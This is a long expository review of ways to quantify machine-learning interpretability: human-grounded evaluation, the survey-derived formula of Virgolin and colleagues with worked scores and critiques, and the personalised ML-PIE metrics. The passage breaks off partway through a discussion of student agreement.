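# Measuring how interpretable a machine-learning model is: metrics learned from people and measures of computational complexity

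## Why interpretability is hard to put into a number

A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer derives from data. It takes the details of a case, such as a patient's test results, and returns an output, such as a risk score. The model's interpretability is, roughly, how well a person can understand how it turns those details into the output. Researchers have not agreed on a much more exact definition. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that papers used the word in several senses, often without saying which, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined.

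Researchers still want a number for interpretability, partly so that they can compare models. A hospital choosing between two equally accurate models would like to know which one its doctors will understand more easily. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) reported no clear consensus on how to evaluate interpretability, and *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* (2019) said that results from different studies could not be compared because there was no common metric. Counting parts helps to compare models of the same kind. For example, a decision tree with five branching points is easier to read than one with five thousand. But counting doesn't work for models of different kinds. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) ask how to compare a model that uses few input features with one that uses few prototypes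 (stored typical cases).

If people trusted a scale of interpretability, regulators could also use it to set a limit. The European Union's data protection regulation requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but Lalor and Guo (2022) point out in *Measuring algorithmic interpretability* that it does not specify how much detail is enough. Practitioners already set limits informally when they cap the depth of a decision tree.

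Training is the most demanding use of an interpretability score. A training algorithm compares a great many candidate models and keeps the better ones, so the score must be quick to compute. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2020) describes how people work without such a score. They train a model, look at it, change a setting and train again until the result seems readable enough.

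### What a reader can do with a small model

Take a made-up decision tree for loan applications:

- Income of 30,000 or less: refuse.
- Income above 30,000 and debts of 10,000 or less: approve.
- Income above 30,000 and debts above 10,000: approve if the applicant has held the same job for more than five years, otherwise refuse.

An experimenter could describe an applicant with an income of 40,000, debts of 12,000 and three years in the job, and ask for the model's output, which is "refuse". The experimenter could then ask what the output would be if the debts were 9,000 (approve) or if the income were 45,000 (still refuse).

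Researchers can ask the same kind of question about formulas. In one sample item from the survey by Virgolin and colleagues, respondents see the formula $\frac{5x_1+1}{\cos(x_2-3.14)}$ with $x_1=8$ and $x_2=6.28$, and choose from four possible outputs. The numerator is 41 and the cosine of 3.14 is almost exactly −1, so the answer is −41. In another item, respondents say whether $5\sin^{0.5}(x-3.14)$ is bounded and whether it is always defined as $x$ runs from −1 to 1. For positive $x$ the sine is negative and has no real square root, so the function is bounded but not always defined.

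Lipton uses the term *simulatability* for a person's ability to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, "step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". He notes that there may be two kinds, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work behind one prediction, because the two can grow at very different rates. A full tree ten levels deep has 1,023 branching points, but a single case passes through only ten of them. Reasonable time is subjective, though Lipton thinks human limits narrow the range to a few orders of magnitude. He concludes that no family of models is inherently interpretable, because a deep enough tree or a long enough list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

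*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation in a model has an intuitive explanation. The loan tree has this property because "debts above 10,000" means something on its own, but it would lose it if its inputs were anonymous composites of forty database columns. Lipton warns against relying too heavily on decomposability even where it seems to hold. For example, the weight that a linear model gives to vaccination when predicting flu may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or weak immunity, so a reader who takes the weight at face value can be badly misled.

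The question about debts of 9,000 is an example of the *"what if" task*, in which a person who has already worked through one input predicts the output after a small change to it. Slack, Friedler and colleagues gave the task this form in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), crediting the idea to Lipton and to earlier work by Ribeiro and colleagues. Their example is a defence attorney whose client has received a risk score from a model. The attorney may want to check that the score is correct, which requires simulatability, and to argue about how much it would change if some fact about the client were slightly different.

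A reader can have one of these abilities and lack another. With a calculator, a reader can get −41 from the first formula above without realizing that the output grows without bound in magnitude as $x_2$ approaches 4.71, where the cosine passes through zero. Another reader might see that immediately but make a mistake in the arithmetic.

### Testing with people, and testing without them

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels by how close they come to actual use. *Application-grounded* evaluation measures whether real users do the real task better, for instance whether doctors make better diagnoses with the model's help. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend using explanations written by other people as the baseline. This kind of evaluation gives the most direct evidence but is the most expensive. *Human-grounded* evaluation also tests people, but simplifies the task so that laypeople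 can take part. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output, or say what would have to change to make the output different. The loan and formula questions are human-grounded.

*Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a formal quantity as a proxy for interpretability, such as the depth of a decision tree, and shows that a new method does well on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate once someone has validated the proxy, or the class of models, in experiments with people. They also allow it when a method is still immature or experiments on people would be unethical. If nobody has tested the proxy with people, even excellent results on it support claims only about the proxy, not about interpretability.

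Proxies matter most in *symbolic regression*, which learns a model in the form of a mathematical formula. The computer searches for the shape of the equation as well as fitting its coefficients, whereas in ordinary regression a person chooses the shape. A common search method is *genetic programming*, which starts with a population of random formulas and selects those that fit the data better as parents. It makes new formulas by swapping pieces between parents (recombination) and altering single symbols at random (mutation), then repeats the cycle for many generations. When the goals are low error and high interpretability, usually no single formula is best on both. A popular proxy for interpretability is the number of symbols, with fewer being better. Suppose formula A has an error of 10 and five symbols, B an error of 6 and nine symbols, and C an error of 8 and twelve symbols. C is discarded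 because B is better on both measures, while A and B are kept because each is better than the other on one. The remaining formulas form the *trade-off front*, from which the user picks. A different proxy would leave a different set of formulas on the front.

### What validating a proxy involves

Social scientists have long had to measure things they cannot observe, and they say a measure has *construct validity* if it captures what it is said to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this idea to debates about fair algorithms. Its simplest example is income as a proxy for socioeconomic status, which mostly works but misclassifies an artist with a large fortune and a small income. In a more damaging case, several American health care models used patients' past costs as a proxy for their need for care. Black and white patients with similar needs had very different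 costs because their access to care differed, and in one such model only 18% of the patients selected for extra help were Black.

Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, and several of their tests apply directly to interpretability: whether a measure covers everything that belongs to the concept, whether it agrees with other measures of the same concept, and whether it predicts outcomes that were not used to construct it. Agreement is weak evidence if the other measures are themselves unvalidated. For example, formula size and the number of calculations will tend to rise together even if neither has much to do with understanding. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), following the psychologist Samuel Messick, adds the question of whether a score generalises across populations, settings and tasks. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the framework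 to language models that grade the output of other systems.

Lalor and Guo also distinguish *reflective* measures from *formative* ones. A reflective measure changes because interpretability has changed. For example, if someone replaces a tree with a neural network, readers presumably get slower and make more mistakes. Changing a formative measure changes interpretability, as when someone makes a tree deeper. A training algorithm needs formative measures, which it can compute from the model alone, but the evidence that they work has to come from reflective measures, and so from people.

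Studies of people, however, measure different things: *performance* (what people get right and how long they take), *confidence* (how sure they are of their answers) and *preference* (which model or explanation they like, trust or find easier). These often don't rise and fall together. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites one earlier study in which people's confidence in their performance was negatively associated with how well they did, and another in which people were significantly more confident about one model's predictions but made decisions that did not reflect it. A metric fitted to one of these measures may therefore not predict the other two.

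### Five positions, and the case for having no single number

Virgolin and colleagues learn a metric from people by fitting a weighted sum of a formula's features to the survey answers of many respondents. Other researchers think people differ too much to share one metric, so they learn a separate one for each person. Slack and colleagues count the operations a computer executes when it runs the model on one input, as a stand-in for the work a person would have to do. More theoretical research ranks whole classes of model by how hard it is for a computer to answer precise questions about them, such as the fewest input changes that would reverse a decision (one, for the refused loan applicant). Others reject a single number and measure how well people do on each task.

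Interpretability is hard to put into a single number because the concept covers several properties, and a model can have some without the others. Lipton shows that whether linear models, which add up weighted inputs, are more interpretable than deep neural networks, as people often say, depends on the definition. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will reach a unique solution, but they can't prove this for deep networks. However, a linear model with thousands of inputs is too large for anyone to simulate, and to match a network's accuracy it often needs heavily engineered inputs, which make it less decomposable. The network tends to work on raw inputs whose meaning is plain. A single score would have to trade these properties off against each other, and nothing in the models themselves determines how much each should count. Jacobs and Wallach make the same point about contested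 concepts in general. They argue that one measure is unlikely to capture a concept that people understand in several ways, and that apparent disagreements about formulas are often about what people value.

How interpretable a model is also depends on who is using it and for what. A doctor at the bedside has to take in an explanation quickly, while a scientist may spend days on one. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that experts may even prefer a somewhat larger model if it confirms facts they already know, in which case a scale that rates smaller models as more interpretable would rank models in the wrong order for them. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) defines interpretability as always relative to a given person and task. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), which reports a user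 study, calls any universal measure ill-defined and acknowledges that its own measure tested only whether a novice, shown ranked lists of important features, could tell which of two models was more accurate.

The best experimental support comes from Buçinca and colleagues, who showed people photographs of meals along with a simulated AI's explanation of its verdict on the fat content. The explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. In the first experiment, 183 people did a simplified task, predicting what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time with either type of explanation, and 62% said they would rather work with the AI that showed similar meals. In the second, people judged the fat content themselves with the AI's help, and 63% of the 65 who saw explanations preferred the ingredient lists. Yet when the AI was wrong, they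 gave the right answer 63% of the time with similar meals and only 48% with ingredient lists. Preferences on the simplified task therefore failed to predict preferences on the real one, where most people preferred the explanations that were less helpful for catching the AI's mistakes.

This striking result has some limits. The second preference figure only just reached statistical significance, although Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. Only preference reversed, since performance on the simplified task did not differ. The experiments also compared two styles of explanation for a simulated system, whereas an interpretability metric would compare whole models.

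Some evidence also suggests that results can carry over between tasks. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, gave people sets of rules about the food or medicine that suited imaginary aliens. Participants had to work out a recommendation, check one, or say whether a change in the circumstances would alter the verdict. Newly defined concepts affected performance more than repeated terms did, and the trends held across all three tasks and both domains. If every task behaved like that, a single number might work fairly well. But all three tasks required people to read the rules, whereas participants judging a meal for themselves could ignore the explanation. Scores may well carry over from one simplified task to another but not to real use.

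Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a table that would show whether one number can capture interpretability. It has a row for every real task, a column for every method, and people's measured performance in each cell. One score per method would be enough to rank the methods only if every row put them in the same order. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect the table to be expensive, because each cell requires its own study in a real application. Lalor and Guo object to relying on user studies for much the same reason, and add that such studies cannot explain why one algorithm is easier to understand than another. They propose a universal score computed from theory, but it still depends on the reader because it takes the user group's knowledge as an input.

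Measuring interpretability task by task is not feasible during training. Virgolin and colleagues ran their search with 1,000 formulas at a time for 100 generations, so a single run required scoring about 100,000 candidates, too many for any panel of readers.

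## Fitting one metric to many people's answers

Readers can't score 100,000 candidate formulas, but they can answer questions about a sample before training begins. A researcher can then look for a rule that uses features a computer can count to predict how well people handled each kind of formula. The computer can then apply that rule to every candidate.

### Why take the weights from data

One reason to fit a metric to people's answers is that nobody knows in advance which features of a model make it hard to understand, or how much each one matters. Researchers in genetic programming have mostly devised their own scoring rules instead. *A Comparison of Structural Complexity Metrics for Explainable Genetic Programming* (Brotto Rebuli, Giacobini and colleagues, 2023) describes several. La Cava and colleagues gave each operation a value from 1 to 4 for its mathematical complexity and added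 up the values. Kommenda and colleagues started with 1 for a constant and 2 for a variable, and combined these values upwards through the operations.

Keijzer and Foster proposed a measure called visitation length. It treats a formula as a tree with the last operation at the root, and adds the depths of all the symbols to the number of symbols. A sum of four variables has a visitation length of 19 when written as $((a+b)+c)+d$ and 17 when written as $(a+b)+(c+d)$. We can't tell from the definition whether readers find the second version a little easier or notice no difference, but an experiment could test this.

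Formula size, the popular choice, rests on the strongest assumption, that every symbol is equally hard for a reader. The sum $x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5$ has nine symbols and $\sin(\sqrt{x_1})$ has three, so by size the sum is three times as hard. Yet most people can add five numbers in their heads, and very few can take the sine of a square root. Equal weights are therefore hard to defend, and the obvious alternative is to estimate the weights from people's actual answers.

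In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim sketched the idea of finding the important features from data, and Virgolin and colleagues present their survey formula as a concrete version of it. None of the earlier work they review on interpretable genetic programming had learned its proxy from data. The most similar work they found was an art project in which McCormack and Lomas trained a neural network on people's aesthetic rankings of images and used it to steer the evolution of new ones.

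Drawing on their experience of bringing research into clinical practice, Virgolin, Medvet and colleagues (2022) argue in *Less is More* that the field needs better ways of modelling interpretability to make its formulas as useful as possible.

Learning from data sets the weights, but someone still has to choose which features the computer counts. A feature that nobody thought to include gets no weight, however much it bothers readers.

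### The survey

Virgolin and colleagues used a program to generate 1,000 random formulas, represented as trees at most four levels deep. The formulas could contain four variables, the whole numbers from 0 to 10, the constants 3.14 and 6.28 (π and 2π), and eight operations: addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, powers, square roots, sines and cosines. The program simplified the formulas and discarded those that would have made pointless questions, such as formulas that always give the same output or whose powers make the output extremely large.

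They used these formulas to prepare 1,000 questions on simulatability and 1,000 on decomposability. There was no standard way to measure either. For simulatability, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had earlier asked people to estimate the output of a linear model and recorded how far off they were. Virgolin and colleagues used multiple-choice questions instead. Respondents picked the output of a formula if it had several variables, as in the earlier example whose answer was −41, or its graph if it had only one.

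Lipton's decomposability was harder to turn into a question, so Virgolin and colleagues narrowed it to the variables. They fixed all the variables but one, let that one vary within an interval, and asked whether the output stayed bounded, was always defined, was ever zero or was ever negative.

The survey ran on a web page. Respondents first said how often they dealt with mathematical expressions, how long they had worked or studied in a field related to mathematics, how complex their usual formulas were and how well they coped with complex ones. They then answered eight randomly drawn questions, four of each kind. Each question had four options, one of them correct, so random guessing would be right a quarter of the time. Respondents also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4.

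Virgolin and colleagues emailed the survey to research groups and departments at their own institutes, aiming for both students and faculty, and posted it on Twitter and a Reddit forum for casual mathematics. In about 35 days they collected 334 responses to the eight-question survey, or 2,672 answers. Those channels are far more likely to reach people who are comfortable with formulas than, say, hospital doctors.

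### From 2,672 answers to 73 data points

With 2,672 answers spread over 2,000 possible questions, the average question got 1.3 answers. Nobody can estimate what share of people would get a question right from one or two attempts, so the researchers had to pool answers across formulas. They described each formula by four counts:

- its size $\ell$, meaning the number of variables, constants and operations;
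- the number of operations, $n_{o}$;
- the number of non-arithmetic operations, $n_{nao}$;
- the number of consecutive compositions of non-arithmetic operations, $n_{naoc}$, which captures nesting such as the sine of a cosine.

All answers about formulas with the same four counts then went into one group. For example, $x_1+\sin(x_2)$ and $\sqrt{x_3}\div 7$ both have four symbols, two operations, one non-arithmetic operation and no nesting, so they would count as the same formula. Virgolin and colleagues call the choice of features crucial because it determines which answers can be distinguished in the fit.

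They also pooled the two kinds of question, assuming that simulatability and decomposability were equally good proxies. They did not split respondents by expertise, because there were too few respondents and their expertise was too unevenly spread. After they dropped every group with fewer than ten answers, 73 groups remained, averaging at most about 37 answers each.

Each group needed a single number for the metric to predict. If $c$ is the share of correct answers in the group and $k$ is the mean confidence on the scale from 1 to 4, the label is

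$$\phi = c\cdot\frac{k-1}{3}.$$

Suppose a group has twelve answers, nine of them correct, with a mean confidence of 3.2. The share correct is 0.75, the rescaled confidence is 0.73, and the label is their product, 0.55. Virgolin and colleagues include confidence because people who are less sure of an answer are presumably less sure that they interpreted the formula correctly. A group that was completely confident but right only 55% of the time would get the same label, which is one reason to doubt that the label measures understanding.

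### The fit

The labels were unevenly distributed, so Virgolin and colleagues sorted them into bins and gave more weight to groups from bins with few labels. Otherwise, unusually easy or hard formulas would have had much less influence on the fit than typical ones.

They then fitted an *elastic net*, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. In general form, it picks the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

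$$\sum_i w_i\,(\phi_i-\beta_0-\beta^{\top}x_i)^2+\lambda_1\sum_j|\beta_j|+\lambda_2\sum_j\beta_j^2,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the label of group $i$, $x_i$ holds its four counts and $w_i$ is its weight. The first sum is the prediction error. The other two hold the coefficients down, and the settings $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ control how hard. A penalty of this kind is useful here because the four counts overlap: every operation also adds to the size, and every non-arithmetic operation also adds to the number of operations. When inputs overlap like this, ordinary regression can give one of them a large positive coefficient and another a large negative one that nearly cancels it, and the pair can change wildly if a few data points change.

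Virgolin and colleagues chose a linear model partly because 73 data points were too few for a more complex one and partly because they wanted the metric itself to be readable. They note that with more data, a metric could use more sophisticated features or even be a black box.

To test the fit they used leave-one-out cross-validation. They fitted the model to 72 groups, predicted the label of the remaining one, and repeated this until every group had been the one left out. The final coefficients are averages over these rounds. With the label written as a percentage, the survey formula is

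$$\hat\phi = 79.1-0.2\,\ell-0.5\,n_{o}-3.4\,n_{nao}-4.5\,n_{naoc}.$$

The metric is moderately accurate. The usual measure of accuracy is $R^2$, which is 1 if all the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than predicting the average label every time. The weighted $R^2$ was 0.506 on the groups used for fitting and 0.545 on the groups left out, though it is normally lower on the groups left out. The four counts therefore account for roughly half of the variation between groups. The metric predicts group averages, which are steadier than individual answers, so it would be much less accurate at predicting how one person will do on one formula.

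Virgolin and colleagues also report a mean weighted absolute error of 26%, which probably means 26% of the label rather than 26 percentage points. Their labels run from about 30 to 90, and the weighting makes them count roughly as if they were evenly spread. Guessing 60 every time would then be off by about 15 points on average, and a model that explains half of the variation should do better than that. Even as a percentage of the label, the error is large, at about 16 points for a group whose label is 60.

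### Scoring a formula by hand

The previous example from the survey, $\frac{5x_1+1}{\cos(x_2-3.14)}$, contains two variables, three constants and five operations: a multiplication, an addition, a division, a subtraction and a cosine. Its size is therefore 10. Only the cosine is non-arithmetic, and since it is applied to a subtraction and sits under a division, it is not nested with another non-arithmetic operation. The score is

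$$79.1-0.2\times10-0.5\times5-3.4\times1-4.5\times0=71.2.$$

That is the label of a group with about 85% correct answers and a mean confidence of about 3.5 out of 4.

The zero in the last term depends on how one reads the definition, and the published descriptions differ. The 2020 paper has the number of consecutive compositions, which most naturally means how many times one non-arithmetic operation is applied directly to the result of another. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021), in *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation*, say they take the feature from the 2020 work but define it as the maximum length of consecutive compositions. If a lone cosine is a chain of length one, the fraction above loses another 4.5 points and scores 66.7. Brotto Rebuli and colleagues have a third wording, the number of consecutive non-arithmetic operators. (They also print the constant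 as 79.2, which makes no difference to which of two formulas scores higher.)

According to the description of *pyNSGP*, the program that Virgolin and colleagues released with the 2020 paper, setting `use_interpretability_model=True` replaces formula size with the linear model. The description refers to the paper for the model itself, so it doesn't resolve the question.

The paper's results suggest, however, that the program counted a lone non-arithmetic operation as a chain of one. During training, Virgolin and colleagues left out the constant 79.1 and used only the points deducted. For one set of solutions to a standard test problem, they report a median size of 6 and a median deduction of 10.5. With the operations available in that experiment, a formula of six symbols can lose about that much only if it has two arithmetic operations and one non-arithmetic operation standing alone, and the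 last penalty still applies once (1.2 + 1.5 + 3.4 + 4.5 = 10.6). Without that penalty, the deduction would be 6.1. The evidence is weak, though, because the two medians may come from different formulas.

The table gives scores under both readings.

| Formula | Size | Operations | Non-arithmetic operations | Score, counting nested pairs | Score, using the longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5$ | 9 | 4 | 0 | 75.3 | 75.3 |
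| $\frac{5x_1+1}{\cos(x_2-3.14)}$ | 10 | 5 | 1 | 71.2 | 66.7 |
| $x_1+x_2+\dots+x_{11}$ | 21 | 10 | 0 | 69.9 | 69.9 |
| $\sin(x_1)+\sin(x_2)$ | 5 | 3 | 2 | 69.8 | 65.3 |
| $5\sqrt{\sin(x-3.14)}$ | 7 | 4 | 2 | 64.4 | 59.9 |

Different readings of the survey formula can rank the same expressions differently. The fraction with the cosine scores as slightly more interpretable than a sum of eleven variables if only nested pairs count, but less interpretable if the longest chain counts. Anyone who reuses the formula should say which version they computed.

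Under either reading, the ranking differs greatly from a ranking by size. The sum of eleven variables is by far the largest formula in the table, yet it scores better than $5\sqrt{\sin(x-3.14)}$, which is a third as long, and that seems right. But the gap between the best and worst scores in the table is only about 15 points, roughly the typical error for a group with a label of 60. The survey formula may still be useful for sorting thousands of candidates, where errors partly average out, but it is a poor basis for telling a hospital that one formula is clearer than another.

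### What the weights mean

Because the counts overlap, one change to a formula can incur several penalties. Adding one more variable to a sum adds two symbols and one operation, which lowers the score by 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.9 points. Taking the sine of part of a formula adds one symbol, one operation and one non-arithmetic operation, which lowers the score by 4.1 points, or by 8.6 if the sine is directly nested with another non-arithmetic operation. (If the longest chain is what counts, the first isolated sine in a formula already lowers the score by 8.6.) By the survey's results, an isolated sine makes a formula harder to interpret by about as much as four or five extra terms in a sum, and a nested one by about as much as nine or ten. Measured by formula size alone, an extra term adds more complexity than a sine, because it adds two symbols rather than one.

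Each coefficient gives the points a formula loses per additional unit, so a factor's importance also depends on how much its count varies. Virgolin and colleagues call nesting the most important factor because it has the largest coefficient, but formulas vary much more in size than in nesting. In the sum of eleven variables, size and the number of operations together take off 9.2 points, a larger drop than two levels of nesting would cause. A better comparison would multiply each coefficient by how much its count varies across the survey's formulas.

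Brotto Rebuli and colleagues point out that the survey formula's four counts distinguish operations only by whether they are arithmetic and ignore how many different variables appear. A square root therefore gets the same score as a cosine, although most people can estimate $\sqrt{10}$ and few can estimate $\cos(10)$. The expression $x_1\times x_1\times x_1$ gets the same score as $x_1\times x_2\times x_3$, even though a reader has to keep track of only one quantity in the first. The formula also ignores the size of constants, so multiplying by 3.14 gets the same score as multiplying by 1.

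In 2021, Virgolin and colleagues built a metric for individual users that kept the four features and added the number of constants and the number of distinct variables. *An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models* (Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar system, but one of its descriptions of a formula counts each operation and each variable separately, so a metric could learn that square roots are easier than logarithms. With the seven operations they allowed and a dataset of 13 variables, that description has 24 numbers. Fitting 24 weights to the 73 data points of the 2020 survey would leave about three points per weight. In Nadizar and colleagues' own experiments, more expressive descriptions were harder to learn from limited feedback.

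### Other kinds of model

The method isn't specific to formulas. Virgolin and colleagues suggest applying it next to decision trees. Researchers would generate random trees, ask people what the trees output and how they behave, choose some counts (such as depth, number of branches and number of distinct inputs) and fit the weights. The survey formula has already been used without this refitting. Nadizar and colleagues report that Custode and Iacca later adopted it in their work on reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and reward), where they evolve decision trees. The 334 respondents answered questions only about formulas, so anyone who applies the survey weights to trees is assuming that they are valid for trees too.

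A decade earlier, researchers on *fuzzy rule systems* had tried to build an interpretability index from people's judgements. A fuzzy system uses rules such as "if the room is warm and the air is humid, run the fan fast". Its conditions can be partly true, so a room at 24 degrees might count as warm to a degree of 0.6. People can read each rule as an ordinary sentence, but a system may have dozens of rules with many overlapping terms, and researchers had proposed various indices of how readable the whole system is.

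Alonso, Magdalena and González-Rodríguez (2009), in *Looking for a good fuzzy system interpretability index*, ran a web poll to evaluate the most widely used interpretability indexes. The answers varied so much that they at first seemed to have nothing in common, but on closer comparison the researchers found some distinct user profiles. They concluded that defining a numerical index would not be enough to win wide acceptance, and that an index had to adapt to the problem and to what the user considers good quality.

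The following year, Alonso and Magdalena (2010), in *combining users preferences and quality criteria into a new index*, derived such an index from the poll using two techniques from decision theory. The analytic hierarchy process breaks a broad judgement, such as overall quality, into levels of narrower criteria. In its classical form, people compare the criteria in pairs to say how much each one matters. Ordered weighted averaging then combines the scores, but it attaches the weights to the scores' positions from best to worst instead of to particular criteria. Suppose a system scores 0.9 for having few rules and 0.4 for having clear terms, and a user puts a weight of 0.3 on the better score and 0.7 on the worse one. The result is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55, whichever criterion has the worse score. A user who can't tolerate any serious weakness would put all the weight on the worst score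 and get 0.4. Alonso and Magdalena adjust the weights to fit the index to the rankings that different users expect.

This fitting is looser than the 2020 regression. The weights of the survey formula minimise a measured error, so its prediction error can be measured on groups of answers that were not used to fit it. Alonso and Magdalena illustrate their index with a simple example in which it automatically assesses several fuzzy systems. Such an example can show that the index is practical to compute, but not how well it would predict the judgements of people who did not take part in the poll.

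Alonso and colleagues treated disagreement between people as their main finding, while Virgolin and colleagues averaged over it when they merged the answers. Averaging may be more defensible for the second project's data, because whether a function is bounded has a correct answer, while whether twenty short rules are better than eight long ones is largely a matter of taste. Still, two readers can find different things hard, and a pooled average describes neither. Each person in the 2020 survey answered only eight questions, drawn at random from 2,000, so the survey could hardly have shown whether one respondent struggled with nesting and another with length.

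## Learning a separate metric for each person

A reader who uses logarithms every day may find $\ln(x_1)+x_2$ easier than a sum of eight variables, while a reader who hasn't seen a logarithm since school may find it much harder. A metric fitted to both readers' answers might rate the two formulas about equally, which would be wrong for both readers.

Virgolin and colleagues raised this problem in 2021, a year after they published the survey formula. They argued that whether a person finds a model interpretable depends on that person's background, and that how interpretable the model needs to be depends on what is at stake. To address this, they proposed ML-PIE (Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation), which learns one user's metric while it searches for formulas for them.

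Readers probably differ in which models they find interpretable. *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) uses a psychological theory of how people interpret numbers to predict that interpretability varies with a reader's numeracy, expertise in data science and enjoyment of hard thinking. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) took an equation that predicts loan defaults from 42 inputs and simplified it into several shorter forms, including an if-then rule and a points-based scorecard. Finance professionals and AI researchers differed in which forms they preferred.

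However, a personal metric is useful only if people would rank models differently. If one reader is better at mathematics than another, both may still find the same formulas hardest, and a pooled metric would rank the formulas correctly for both. Some of the evidence for individual differences doesn't distinguish differences in ability from differences in ranking. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* analysed the answers of 796 people with a statistical model that gave each person an ability and each example an easiness. Ability varied between people, though easiness varied more between examples. But the statistical model adds the two together, so it ranks the examples in the same order for everyone. The study also measured whether people answered correctly, not which explanations they found clearer.

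### How ML-PIE learns from one user

ML-PIE runs a genetic programming search with 256 formulas at a time for 50 generations, which takes about ten minutes. Formulas can have up to 25 symbols and use the four arithmetic operations, cubes, logarithms and the larger of two values. The search has two goals, low error and high interpretability, and a small neural network estimates interpretability.

While the search runs, a web page shows the user two of its formulas, and the user clicks on the one they find more interpretable. The network learns from the answer, and the next pair appears. Virgolin and colleagues collected answers during the search so that people would judge the kinds of formula it was producing, since a sample prepared in advance might contain many irrelevant ones. The search doesn't wait for the user, so if the user is slow, it follows a metric that has learned from very few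 answers.

The network doesn't see the formula itself. It receives six numbers: the four counts from the survey formula (with nesting defined as the longest chain), the number of constants and the number of distinct variables. These pass through three layers of 100 units each and produce a score between −1 and 1. If the network gives the two formulas the scores $\hat\psi_1$ and $\hat\psi_2$, the loss that training tries to reduce is

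$$L = l\,(\hat\psi_1-\hat\psi_2),$$

where $l$ is −1 if the user picked the first formula and 1 if the user picked the second. Suppose the scores are 0.2 and 0.5 but the user picks the first. The loss is then −1 × (0.2 − 0.5) = 0.3, and training reduces it by raising the first score and lowering the second. Had the scores been 0.5 and 0.2, the loss would have been −0.3. The loss never tells the network what value a score should have, but the search mainly needs to know which formulas rank above which.

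This loss pushes the two scores apart equally hard whether the user found the choice obvious or almost impossible. The page also gave users no way to mark a pair as equally clear. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) argues that forcing people to choose when they are undecided can waste information, or even distort what a system learns about their priorities.

ML-PIE shows the user the formulas whose scores are most uncertain so far, because answers about those should be more informative. It estimates the uncertainty using *dropout*, which switches off a random quarter of the units in each layer every time the network runs. The system scores each formula ten times this way, then takes the average as the score and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. For example, the uncertainty is low if all ten scores fall between 0.28 and 0.32, and much higher if they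 range from −0.3 to 0.6.

Before the user's first click, the system briefly trains the network on 100 random formulas scored with the survey formula. This gives the search a sensible goal even if the user hardly responds.

Virgolin and colleagues tested the design using the survey formula to simulate the user's answers and formula size for the warm-up. The network learned the ranking faster when they asked about the most uncertain formulas. It also did better than a network trained on numerical ratings, though they gave it twice as many answers, reasoning that a click takes less effort than a rating.

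### How far the students disagreed

The human participants were 61 engineering students in Italy and Sweden. They completed 49 runs on the Boston housing data, where the formulas predict house values from 13 variables, and 45 on the German credit data, where the formulas predict credit approval from 20. They averaged about 100 answers per run. Nobody told them what the variables meant, so they judged the formulas purely as mathematics.

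To see whether the resulting metrics were really personal, Virgolin and colleagues collected about 9,000 distinct formulas from all the students' trade-off fronts and had every student's network rank them. They compared rankings with the *Spearman footrule*, which adds up how many places each formula moves between two rankings. For $r$ formulas with positions $R(f_i)$ and $S(f_i)$, it is

$$\frac{3}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{r}|R(f_i)-S(f_i)|,$$

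where $q$ is $r^2$ if $r$ is even and $r^2-1$ if it is odd. Identical rankings score 0, reversed rankings score 1.5, and a random ranking scores 1 on average. With four formulas, swapping the top two moves two formulas by one place each, so the footrule is 3/16 × 2 = 0.375.

The footrule is easier to interpret when converted to the average number of places a formula moves. For a list of 9,000 formulas, that average is 3,000 times the footrule.

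| Rankings compared | Average footrule | Average places moved in a list of 9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two students' networks | about 0.13 | 390 |
| A student's network and the survey formula | about 0.20 | 600 |
| A student's network and formula size | about 0.25 | 750 |
| Two unrelated rankings | 1 | 3,000 |

On average, the students' networks agreed closely with one another, and less closely with either ready-made proxy, the survey formula or size. The two proxies agreed even less with each other than with the typical student's network. Some pairs of students disagreed far more than average, especially on the German credit data, and Virgolin and colleagues take these cases as support for personal metrics.

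I would expect a low average almost regardless of what students think, because the list ranges from formulas like $3-x_4$ to formulas with 25 symbols, and any sensible reader would rank the short ones near the top.

The extreme cases are also hard to interpret. Two networks may differ because the students have different tastes, because one student clicked carelessly or gave few answers, or because training is partly random. Training two networks on the same student's answers from separate runs would show how much of the disagreement is noise. At least 33 students completed both datasets, so some of the data for this check existed, but Virgolin and colleagues don't report doing it.

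### Agreement that the system may have built in

Three features of the design could have made the students look more alike than they were. First, the feedback page printed each formula's size beneath it, so a student who was unsure or in a hurry could choose the formula with the smaller number. This would pull everyone towards the same ranking. But it can't be the whole explanation, because students who went only by the printed number would have ranked the formulas nearly in order of size, and size was the proxy they agreed with least.

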